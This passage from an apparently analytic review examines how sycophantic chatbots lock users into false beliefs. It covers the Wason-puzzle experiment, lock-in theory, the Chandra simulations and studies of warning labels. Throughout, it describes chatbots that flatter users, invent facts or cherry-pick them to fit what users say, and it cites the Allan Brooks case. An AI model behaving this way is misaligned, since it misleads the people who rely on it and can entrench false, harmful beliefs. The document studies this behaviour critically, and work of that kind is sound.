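The same paper tests the prediction with a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule is that all three numbers must be even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". An example like 8-10-12 fits both rules, but three random even numbers would be unlikely to follow the narrower one. Someone who believes that the examples are a fair sample therefore has good reason to treat 8-10-12 as evidence for the narrower rule.

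In the experiment, 557 people recruited online each talked to a version of GPT-5.1 for three rounds. Each round, they saw a sequence, stated their hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The versions differed in how they chose sequences after the first one.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
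| As it liked (no instructions on sequences) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The uninstructed chatbot matters most because it is the closest to what people use. It behaved much like the version told to confirm. Participants who talked to it found the rule one-fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and they ended slightly more confident than they began. In a fifth condition, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about sequences. In that condition, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate for the uninstructed chatbot, although with about 100 people in each condition the difference could be due to chance. This result gives no sign that flattering language did the harm, and the choice of examples seems a more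 likely cause.

Confidence rose by only 5 points out of 100 over three rounds, which is far short of delusion. Most of the contrast in the table comes from the large drop in confidence among people who saw random sequences. Most of them did not find the rule either, but they learned that their first guess was wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can keep a mistaken idea from being corrected than that it can increase confidence in one. Every sequence also obeyed the true rule, so participants ended up with ideas that were too narrow but not detached from reality.

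Dropout might have exaggerated the advantage of random sequences. In that condition, 16.1% of participants left before the final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose hypotheses the chatbot confirmed. But even if all the participants who dropped out had failed to find the rule, the discovery rate would be about 25%, four times the rate with the uninstructed chatbot. A more serious limitation is that the rule was about even numbers, so participants had little at stake in it.

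A user who knew that the chatbot was selecting its examples could, in principle, correct for it. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) gives reason to doubt that many would. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them more numbers, favouring those on the side they had guessed. The instructions explained this selection, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

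In one task, participants whose first number was 150 then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two numbers that the computer withheld had to be below 100, so their expected value was 70 and the best estimate was 110. People who averaged only the numbers they saw would answer 130. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw stand-ins for the missing numbers. Feedback on earlier tasks did not reduce the error, but a short on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut it by about half. Enke concludes that many people never think of the missing evidence. Neglecting selection is a different mistake from double-counting, but a chatbot that favours supportive examples exploits both. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users, who reason by Bayes' rule, face the same kind of selection.

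### Language models as listeners

Double-counting could also affect the chatbot's half of the loop. A chatbot normally bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier endorsements and the user's enthusiastic summaries of them. If the underlying model treats these as separate pieces of support, *w*₁ will grow as the conversation gets longer.

There is some evidence that language models count an echoed claim as new evidence. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which repetition reversed a model's preference between sources, and another in which paraphrases of a single point outweighed distinct support. Their own study, from October 2026, isolates the problem by asking small language models yes-or-no questions with a calculable answer. In a typical prompt, the question is whether a valve is open, and the prior probability is 65%. Ava, who has been right in eight of ten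 earlier measurements, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report, makes no measurement and also records "open".

Ava's report should raise the probability to about 85%, and Cleo's should leave it there. A model that counted Cleo's report as a second measurement as good as Ava's would raise the probability to 94%. The prompt clearly labels every report and notes any earlier report it cites, so a model has all the information it needs to distinguish a relay from a measurement.

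The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to give the right probabilities on thousands of such problems. They then added a chain of relays, each quoting the model's own previous estimate back to it. The correct response was to leave the estimate unchanged. After eight relays, the models' estimates had moved by an average of 1.0 and 1.1 log-odds units. Almost all of Qwen's shift had happened by the fourth relay, while Phi's estimates were still moving at the eighth.

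This average ignores direction, so it doesn't show by itself that the models became overconfident. A second, more informative comparison used pairs of prompts in which the same person reported the same result, once as a relay and once as a new measurement. The researchers compared the difference between the model's two answers with the correct difference. Perfect discrimination would give a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.03 for Qwen and 0.07 for Phi, so the models hardly distinguished relayed results from new measurements.

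Huang and colleagues then trained fresh copies of both models with additional rules. A model's answer should stay the same when a relay arrives, and it should change by the same amount after a new measurement however many relays came before. This provenance training cut the movement after eight relays by about 90%, to 0.09 and 0.12 units, and raised the slopes to 0.78 and 0.77. Errors on new measurements were about the same as before, so the models had not just become less responsive to all input.

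Part of the 90% improvement may come from practice with relays rather than from the added rules. The provenance training included relays, while the ordinary training set contained new measurements but no pure relays. Models trained on the ordinary set therefore saw many examples in which another report should change the answer and none in which it should not.

In each of three rounds, the last experiment fed the model's estimate back into the prompt as a report, followed by one to three relays from simulated people. The number of relays increased with the model's confidence and people's trust in it, and trust rose or fell with the model's confidence. For instance, three people relayed a 95% estimate when trust was high (0.8), but only one relayed a 65% estimate when trust was low (0.2). After ordinary training, the average movement was 1.3 units for Qwen and 1.1 for Phi, and provenance training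 reduced it by 71% and 91%, respectively.

The simulated people followed a fixed rule, so these figures measure only the model's half of the loop. The larger obstacle to using the method in a real chatbot is that the prompts included where every report came from. A user who types "a friend of mine who works in cryptography thinks this is solid" doesn't mention that the friend was reacting to a summary ChatGPT wrote. Huang and colleagues point out that errors in either direction would do harm. A model would count evidence twice if it mistook a relayed claim for an observation, and would discard evidence if it made the opposite mistake.

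### When agreement is real evidence

People can also make the mistake of treating all agreement as an echo. A user who did so would learn nothing from a doctor who confirmed their self-diagnosis. Agreement from a knowledgeable source can be a good reason to become more confident, and language models know a great deal that their users don't.

Whether an echoed claim is new evidence depends on how likely the source would have been to agree if the claim were false. If a chatbot endorses 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, its endorsement is one and a half times as likely for a true claim, so it should raise an undecided user's confidence from 50% to 60%. If it endorses 90% of true and false claims alike, its endorsement adds no evidence, however much the chatbot knows, because its knowledge doesn't affect its answer.

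*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes an economic model in which people in a line each decide whether to adopt something, after receiving a private hint and seeing the choices of those ahead of them. Ann goes first and follows her hint, so the others can infer it from her choice. Bob follows his hint if it agrees with Ann's choice and tosses a coin if it doesn't, so the others learn a little less from his choice. If both adopt, Carol does best to adopt whatever her own hint is, so the people behind her learn nothing from her choice. The same is true for everyone after her.

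If each hint is right 70% of the time, Ann's adoption justifies 70% confidence and Bob's raises it to 75%. Carol's adoption looks the same as Ann's from outside but adds no evidence, so confidence should stay at 75%, even after a hundred people have adopted. An onlooker who counted each adoption as a separate hint would reach 93% after three people and 99.98% after ten.

A chatbot's first opinion of a claim may be like Ann's choice, if it draws on information from the model's training. Its later opinions in the same conversation are more like those of the people behind Carol, because the model's input now includes its earlier opinion, which it tends to build on. A further endorsement adds evidence only if the chatbot has checked something new or answered an objection that it could have failed to answer.

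The echo formula can also cover a chatbot that adds evidence of its own, *f*, to its echo of the user. The user's conviction then settles at (*e* + *w*₂ × *f*) / (1 − *w*₁ × *w*₂). Suppose the user's evidence is 0.5, both weights are 0.9, and the chatbot has one unit of evidence against the claim (*f* = −1). The user ends up 11% confident in the claim, whereas pooling the evidence correctly would give 38%. The loop has again exaggerated the evidence, this time towards disbelief. Double-counting amplifies the two parties' combined evidence, so it is most dangerous when the chatbot suppresses its evidence against the claim and leaves only the user's hunch to amplify.

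The 50-odd reassurances that ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks came from one model reading one growing conversation, so most of them probably added no evidence beyond the first. If they had been independent, they would have been overwhelming evidence, even from an adviser who was only slightly discerning.

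## When mutual trust locks in a false belief

The echo formula gives the user a fixed amount of evidence at the start, but real users keep coming across new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the parties trust each other too much, no amount of new evidence will overcome the echo. The paper uses the term "lock-in" to mean that feedback has left a group confidently holding a false belief.

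### Measurements, precision and trust

In the model, *N* parties estimate an unknown quantity μ. In every round, each party measures μ with an independent random error of variance σ². A party's private estimate is the average of its own measurements. Its aggregate belief combines that private estimate with the aggregate beliefs the other parties shared in the previous round.

Each estimate has a precision, the inverse of its variance, which expresses how sure the holder is. Precisions of independent estimates add. One measurement has a precision of 1/σ², so after *t* rounds a party's private precision *p* is *t*/σ². The precision *q* of the aggregate beliefs follows the rule:

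next *q* = next *p* + **W** × current *q*

Here *p* and *q* are lists with one entry per party. The trust matrix **W** lists the weight each party gives to each other party's belief. A trust level of 1 means taking the other party's confidence at face value, as if all of it came from separate evidence. A level of 0.5 halves that confidence, and a level of 2 doubles it. The new aggregate belief is an average of the private estimate and the others' previous beliefs, weighted by these precisions. The model builds in persuasion bias because no party subtracts its own influence from the others' beliefs.

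The outcome depends on the spectral radius of **W**, the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. It is the factor by which a signal passed repeatedly among the parties eventually grows or shrinks each round. If it is below 1, every aggregate belief converges on μ. If it is above 1, then with probability one at least one party's aggregate belief fails to converge on μ. The published theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate here instead of the one for the aggregate belief. This seems to be a slip, because a private estimate is a plain average of independent measurements and always converges on μ, and the proof in the appendix tracks the error of the aggregate belief.

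A corollary covers *N* − 1 users who talk to one AI but not to each other. If each user trusts the AI at level λ₂ and the AI trusts each user at level λ₁, the spectral radius is the square root of (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. The whole group therefore locks in when (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1.

### Why the early errors win

Private precision grows linearly, but above the threshold the echoed precision grows exponentially and soon far exceeds everything else. Each new belief is then almost a copy of the last one, so it keeps whatever errors were in the first few measurements.

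For one user and one chatbot, *N* − 1 is 1, so the condition is that the product of the two trust levels is greater than 1. The table shows the user's belief after 100 rounds, calculated for this report and measured in units of the typical error of a single measurement.

| Trust on each side | Product | Error the user expects | Typical actual error | Actual error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
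| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.033 | 0.072 | falls to zero |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.081 | falls to zero |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.0008 | 0.154 | stays at 0.154 |

At equal full trust, which is exactly on the boundary, the user still reaches the truth eventually but is nearly six times too confident after 100 rounds. At a trust level of 1.1, the user is about 190 times too confident and stops improving. The first ten rounds then account for 61% of the final belief, however long the conversation lasts. If this user carried out a decisive test after round 100, worth 10,000 ordinary measurements, it would end up contributing about 3% of their estimate, compared with 99% for a user working alone.

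The locked-in belief may be only slightly false, however. The theorem rules out convergence on the exact truth but sets no minimum error. With 100 users and trust levels of 0.11 in both directions, the corollary's product is again 1.21, but the users' early errors largely cancel out. By the same kind of calculation, the AI's belief settles about 0.03 units from the truth, and a person working alone would need more than 1,200 measurements to do as well. This cancellation depends on the errors being independent, so a misconception shared by all the users from the start would not cancel out.

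As in the averaging models, the aggregate belief always stays within the range of the evidence, but confidence in it keeps growing. The model therefore describes a belief that becomes fixed early, which fits a user who can no longer be talked out of an idea better than one whose ideas become more and more extreme.

### How much a sycophant trusts its user

A sycophantic chatbot that returned the user's belief with the same confidence the user expressed would have a trust level of 1. To go higher, it would have to amplify that confidence, for example by turning "this might be right" into "this is a breakthrough". If the user's trust in the chatbot is 0.5, the chatbot must more than double the user's confidence to lock the pair in. The threshold is the same if the chatbot makes no measurements, but the user then locks in on their own early errors.

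Qiu and colleagues call their condition weak, which is true when many users share one AI. With a million users, trust levels just above 0.001 on both sides would be enough. But a single user and chatbot meet the condition only if at least one of them exaggerates.

For large groups, the condition is easy to meet only because the AI adds up its users' confidence. This would be right for a pollster with a million independent respondents, but the AI's users give answers that already contain its own earlier output. If the AI averaged its users instead, its trust in each would be 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users would cancel out, and lock-in would require users' trust in the AI to exceed 1.

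Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model an AI whose output moves towards a weighted average of users' beliefs. Each user receives one signal at the start, then repeatedly averages their neighbours' beliefs with the AI's output. The beliefs always reach a consensus, and they have no precision in this model, so confidence cannot grow without limit. The harm, as in DeGroot's own model, is that some people's signals count for too much. If the AI updates too quickly, no range of training weights reliably improves on having no AI across the plausible social networks. Fast feedback is a problem both in this model and in that of Qiu and colleagues, but people become overconfident only in the latter.

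### A hundred agents and an authority

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the many-user case with language models. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 agents and one authority for 200 rounds on each of four topics from Change My View, a Reddit debating forum. The topics included whether population decline would be good for future generations and whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority saw beliefs from the group and stated its own, then the agents revised theirs. A separate model scored every belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

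Diversity fell on all four topics, and the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9. The result held across eight runs. On the Ginsburg question, agents who had started near 0.5 finished around 0.9.

The instructions may have produced some of this. They told agents that the authority was an expert, required an unambiguous stance and forbade them to call the issue complex, which would push them away from the middle. They also told the authority to choose among beliefs already present in the group, and repeated copying from a limited pool reduces variety by itself. In one logged exchange, an agent changed sides more easily than most people would. It thought that Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride, but switched to defending her decision after hearing the authority once, although its prompt gave it only "slightly elevated trust".

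No agent received outside evidence, and the four questions have no checkable answers. The simulation therefore shows that the group converged, but not that it converged on a false belief.

The results of such simulations can depend on details of the setup. In an earlier design by Qiu and colleagues, simulated users consulted a tutor and edited a shared list limited to 100 statements. In two of three runs, the whole list ended up being about a single topic, research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the limit, so they dropped the design.

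### New GPT versions and the diversity of ideas

The remaining test used real conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered through a free site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. It covered about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 users over a year. Each new version of GPT was presumably trained on more recent human writing, some of it influenced by earlier versions. If the loop is real, the diversity of users' ideas should turn downward when a new version is released.

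To measure diversity, Qiu and colleagues had a language model extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. A set of messages counts as diverse if two concepts picked from it at random tend to be far apart in the tree. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

The results were mixed. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When the analysis included every kind of concept, diversity fell for both models. The changes at new versions were more consistent. The slope of the trend decreased at all three version switches with data, although on an alternative measure based on the spread of topics, it increased at one of the three, just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). Among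 the most active 1% of users, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were significant, and the main one was not (*p* = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence and are not certain why the drops occurred. A change in who used the site, or in what they used it for, could plausibly explain them instead. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals changed their habits very little. The population changed about three times as much, because new users differed from earlier ones. They also found that a larger release of WildChat contained many automated requests and far too many expert users to represent ordinary ones. Text generation grew from 23% to 55% of the tasks in that data between early 2023 and September 2024. Such a shift could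 change the mix of concepts even if no user's beliefs changed. The per-user analysis by Qiu and colleagues accounts for some of these changes, but it also produced their weakest results.

Comparisons based on release dates can also be misleading. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdrew an earlier finding that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's launch. The original measure had mostly tracked comment length. With a corrected measure, the launch ranked around the 60th percentile of more than 2,000 possible cutoff dates, so it did not stand out. The concept tree is a different measure and may not have this flaw, but the WildChat result would be more convincing if the three version switches stood out from arbitrary dates in a similar test.

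Diversity also does not shrink everywhere people use language models. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, found that vocabulary became wider after language models arrived, although stock phrases also became somewhat more common. People edit papers carefully, so this is weak evidence about chat messages. More importantly, even a clear fall in WildChat's diversity would show only that users were raising a narrower range of ideas, not that they had become surer of them or that the ideas were false.

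### What could break the lock

The theorem assumes that users never realize the AI's replies partly reflect what they told it, so they count the same information twice. Engineers call this data incest. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) illustrates it with people who read restaurant reviews, eat there and then post their own reviews. The paper offers an algorithm that removes the duplicated information, provided the pattern of who heard from whom meets a certain condition. With one user and one chatbot, the user only has to remember what they said last time and subtract it from the reply.

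Few people would do that calculation, but a pair needs much less, because any discount from full trust by either party brings the product below 1. Some laboratory evidence suggests that people do discount. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), participants guessed in turn after seeing some earlier guesses. They showed signs of naive herding, but went against their own information only 37% as often as a fully naive model predicts.

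The chatbot could also do the discounting. After the feedback rounds in their simulation, Huang and colleagues gave each model one new measurement, the kind of evidence that a locked-in belief would outweigh. Provenance training cut the models' error in responding to it by at least 65% for Qwen and 79% for Phi.

The theorem also assumes constant trust, but Qiu and colleagues extended it to trust that differs between users and changes over time. Lock-in still occurs if the changes are gradual and the sum of the users' trust products always stays above some fixed number greater than 1. A sudden loss of trust can reverse it. A user whose trust falls to zero returns at once to their private estimate, which the echo never affected. If both parties' trust falls to 0.9, the accumulated echo shrinks by a tenth each round. The model probably makes this recovery too easy, because it assumes that people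 keep a separate record of what they observed for themselves. Allan Brooks may not have had such a record after so long a conversation.

The model doesn't include anything that could cause such a loss of trust. Users learn about the truth only through small, equally noisy measurements, and a failed prediction doesn't change their trust in the AI. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the social environment pulls users towards the values that work in it. This pull gets stronger the further they drift and doesn't weaken as they grow more confident, so if the environment changes at a steady speed, the user's lag behind it stops growing. But the pull doesn't lower the user's trust, which stays high as long as the assistant agrees.

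Brooks gave up his false belief after a single sceptical verdict from Gemini. In the lock-in model, one more measurement after so many rounds would have almost no effect, so the verdict could change his mind only by destroying his trust in ChatGPT.

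## A rational user and a chatbot that validates

In the lock-in model, users go wrong because they count their own opinions twice. The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't make this mistake. This user updates their belief by Bayes' rule after every reply, and in one version also knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Some of these users still become 99% sure of something false, and how many do depends mainly on whether they correctly understand how the chatbot picks its replies.

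### One round of the conversation

The user wants to know which of two answers to a question is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They start out undecided. Each round then has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so in 70% of rounds and voices the opposite worry in the other 30%.
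2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each fact points towards the true answer with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. The chatbot does not know which answer is true.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever most supports the opinion the user has just voiced. Otherwise it is impartial and reports one of the two facts at random.
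4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, given what they assume about how the chatbot chose.

Suppose the user has voiced a worry about vaccines. The two facts are a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot mentions either one. A fabricating sycophant can mention the allergic reaction or falsely claim that the study found a link. A factual sycophant says only true things, so it mentions the reaction and leaves out the study.

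Chandra and colleagues also compare a naive user, who assumes that the chatbot is always impartial, with an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. The informed user starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then estimates π and the answer to the question together as the replies come in. The chatbot still picks its replies as if the user were naive.

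### What happened in the simulations

Chandra and colleagues varied π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user's confidence in the false answer ever reached 99%.

| User | Sycophant | Rate of catastrophic spirals, compared with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | Higher from π = 0.1 upwards, reaching 0.5 at π = 1 |
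| Naive | Factual | Higher from π = 0.1 upwards, but lower than with a fabricating sycophant |
| Informed | Fabricating | Higher from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then declines from π = 0.6 |
| Informed | Factual | Higher from π = 0.2 upwards, and higher than with a fabricating sycophant |

Informed users had far fewer spirals than naive users with either kind of chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements protects naive users but, surprisingly, makes a sycophantic chatbot more dangerous to informed users (last row).

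At π = 1, a fabricating sycophant passes on no information about the world. Half of the naive users become sure of the truth and the other half become sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues attribute each user's final belief to the opinion that user voiced first. By this report's calculation, the first opinion matches the final one about three-quarters of the time. After one supportive reply, a user is only 60% confident, so they voice the other view 40% of the time, and the chatbot then supports that view.

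A chatbot that makes things up could mislead people without any feedback, so the simulations included a control chatbot that fabricates at random. With probability π, the control sends a randomly chosen claim, and otherwise it is impartial. Its fabrications can still push a user towards the falsehood, but they don't depend on what the user says, so there is no feedback loop. For naive users, the sycophantic chatbot caused significantly more catastrophic spirals than this control at every value of π above zero.

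At π = 0.8, about 14% of naive users would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds with the random fabricator, and more than 40% with the sycophant. These figures, and any below that are not among the reported simulation results, were calculated for this report from the model's parameters. At π = 1, the shares are about 23% and 50%. Fabrication alone therefore does considerable harm to users who take every reply at face value, and feedback at least doubles the share who become this confident in the falsehood.

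### When the chatbot starts to pull towards the falsehood

Each reply moves a naive user's belief by 0.41 in log-odds, so twelve net steps take the user from 50% to 99% confidence. The outcome depends on how likely each step is to go the right way.

Let *s* be the user's confidence in the true answer. When a fabricating sycophant validates, its reply points to the truth only if the user has just voiced the truth, which happens with probability *s*. When the chatbot is impartial, the reply points to the truth with probability 0.6. Together:

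chance of a step towards the truth = π × *s* + 0.6 × (1 − π)

If this chance is above one half, the user tends to move towards the truth, and if it is below one half, towards the falsehood. It equals one half at the balance point:

*s* = 0.6 − 0.1/π

At π = 0.8, the balance point is 0.475. A user who is 50% confident in the truth is just above it, so their confidence tends to rise slightly. Two unlucky replies lower it to 31%, where it tends to fall. As it falls, the user voices the false answer more often and the chatbot supports that answer more often, which strengthens the downward tendency. Above the balance point, the same feedback strengthens the upward tendency. This is why, in the sample conversations that Chandra and colleagues plot for π = 0.8, some users soon become sure of the truth and others of the falsehood.

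A false belief can sustain itself only when π is above 1/6. Below that value there is no balance point, and even a user who is almost certain of the falsehood and voices it in nearly every round gets enough impartial replies to drift back towards the truth.

Spirals are nonetheless already more common at π = 0.1, because Chandra and colleagues count any conversation in which the user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood at some point, even if they later recover. An impartial chatbot occasionally produces a long run of misleading facts, and about 0.8% of its users would reach 99% at some point if the conversation never ended. At π = 0.1, replies to a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood point to the truth 54% of the time instead of 60%. This weaker correction raises the proportion who ever reach 99% to about 3.3%, though all of them would eventually recover if they kept talking. At π =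 0.8, most would not recover, because 88% of the replies to a user who is sure of the falsehood would support it.

By the same calculation, a naive user has a 31% chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood at π = 0.5, and a 40% chance at π = 0.7. Chandra and colleagues take this range, 50–70%, as a rough estimate of π for real chatbots. If both the estimate and the model were right, an implausibly large share of long conversations about an open question, at least three in ten, would lead the user to near-certainty about something false.

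The estimate of π is a weak point. It comes from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions and found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases. That figure includes cases in which the model changed to a correct answer, which made up 44% of all cases. Some of those changes may have been justified corrections, which π is not meant to include. The other changes made up only about 15% of all cases, which as a value of π would be just below 1/6. The data are therefore compatible with both a strong pull towards falsehood and no lasting pull at all. They also come from models that are now well out of date.

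### How true statements mislead

A factual sycophant needs a fact that suits the user, and the world does not always supply one. When the user voices the true answer, at least one of the two facts supports it 84% of the time. When the user voices the false answer, the chatbot finds support for it 64% of the time, and in the other 36% both facts point to the truth and it has to report one of them. The chance of a step towards the truth is then:

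π × (0.36 + 0.48 × *s*) + 0.6 × (1 − π)

A false belief can now sustain itself only if π is above 5/12, or about 0.42. Even then, the user has to get much closer to the falsehood before the pull reverses.

| π | Balance point with a fabricating sycophant | Balance point with a factual sycophant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.24 |
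| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

At π = 1, about 15% of naive users would eventually reach 99% confidence in the falsehood with a factual sycophant, compared with half with a fabricating one. The factual sycophant made only true statements, but it misled these users because they assumed the facts were a random sample, when the chatbot had picked ones that fit their beliefs.

Much of this protection depends on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from, a number that Chandra and colleagues picked for ease of simulation. With five facts, the factual sycophant finds support for the false answer 92% of the time, and the threshold for a self-sustaining false belief drops from 0.42 to 0.19. With ten facts, the threshold is 0.17, almost the same as for a chatbot that can invent facts. A real chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten facts available on any disputed question, so making chatbots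 cite real sources would probably help less than the two-fact simulations suggest, at least on topics where some evidence exists on both sides.

There is some evidence that selected facts have this effect on people. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment that separated a chatbot's one-sided facts from its validation of the user. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in how extreme and certain people's attitudes were, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants also tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, as the naive user does.

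### A user who expects flattery

In the simulations, informed users learn how sycophantic their chatbot is, and their final estimates of π rise with its true value. When π is low, they treat the replies as evidence and grow confident in the truth. When it is high, they discount most of the replies and stay near 50% because they have no reliable source. This is the healthy scepticism an awareness campaign would be meant to produce, but it fails in a minority of conversations.

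A user who keeps voicing the false answer can mistake a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial one, depending on how often it agrees. An impartial chatbot would agree 60% of the time if that answer were true. A fabricating sycophant agrees with the false answer in a share 0.4 + 0.6π of its replies. At π = 1/3, the share is exactly 60%, so the sycophant looks like an impartial chatbot confirming a true claim. At π = 0.8, the share is 88%, more than an impartial chatbot would ever give, and the user becomes suspicious. This probably explains why the spiral rate for informed users falls once π reaches 0.6.

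A factual sycophant agrees with the false answer in 0.4 + 0.24π of its replies, so it matches the honest 60% only at π = 5/6 and never exceeds 64%. The user therefore never sees a suspicious amount of agreement, however sycophantic the chatbot is. Chandra and colleagues similarly argue that the factual sycophant succeeds with informed users because selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones.

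The user can still expose such a chatbot by arguing the other side. If the false answer were true, an honest chatbot would support the opposite view only 40% of the time, whereas the factual sycophant with π = 5/6 supports it 80% of the time. But a user who voices opinions in proportion to belief argues the other side less as they become convinced, so they rarely run the test when they most need it. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), which presents a continuous-time version of the model, recommends running the test deliberately. The user starts several conversations with no firm opinion, leans slightly one way or the other in each, and checks whether the chatbot's evidence changes sides too.

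Real people may not behave like the informed user, whose belief moves back towards 50% when they detect strong sycophancy. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe while using a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. According to Chandra and colleagues, the transcripts show that both he and Allan Brooks eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first disclosed that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they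 were wrong, and the third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the two warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it slightly less objective (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). The warnings did not reliably change how strongly participants believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, a user who trusts the chatbot less automatically gives its replies less weight. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work partly by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change, or that people accept that others are easily flattered but think they themselves are not.

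Their result does not rule out a small benefit. The smallest effect the researchers cared about was 0.15 standard deviations, and the data are compatible with the warnings having reduced participants' belief that they were right by up to 0.2. Whether someone was right in a quarrel also can't be checked, and the conversations lasted only eight turns, compared with a hundred in the simulation. An informed user in the model needs time to notice a pattern of agreement, so a warning might help more in a longer conversation.

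### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics about how someone can influence a rational person who knows their strategy. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate it with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence the judge would acquit everyone. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and can choose how to investigate, but must report the result honestly.

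A perfectly accurate investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more from one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent, which adds another 30. The judge knows how the investigation works and correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

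Bayes' rule requires the judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all defendants, to stay at 30%. It does here, since the judge's belief is 50% for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40. But the rule does not constrain how the belief is spread among the defendants, and the prosecutor arranges for it to reach exactly the threshold for as many of them as possible. In the same way, a sycophantic chatbot can make some informed users more confident in a falsehood, provided that others become less confident in it.

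The comparison has limits. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, whereas the sycophantic chatbot supports whichever answer the user just gave. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the result once it is known, but the fabricating sycophant distorts its facts and the factual one conceals the fact that does not suit the user. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, while the informed user has to guess π.

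The threshold makes a bigger difference. The judge convicts at 50% confidence, but a catastrophic spiral requires 99%. If the judge also required 99%, the best possible investigation would produce only 30.3 convictions per 100 defendants, of which only 0.3 would be of innocent people. Manipulation can therefore lead a rational person who understands the evidence to make many doubtful decisions, but very few confident mistakes.

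The same limit applies to the informed user. Suppose the user has the right model of the chatbot and starts at even odds. The odds they give the false answer will rise in some conversations and fall in others, but will still average 1 across conversations. The odds can therefore reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99, however long the conversations last. This limit applies to the average rate over all the values of π that the user considers possible, so the rate can exceed 1% at some values if it is lower at others. When the chatbot is impartial and the user knows it, the rate is 0.8%, which is already close to the limit.

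### Does "ideal" describe the naive user?

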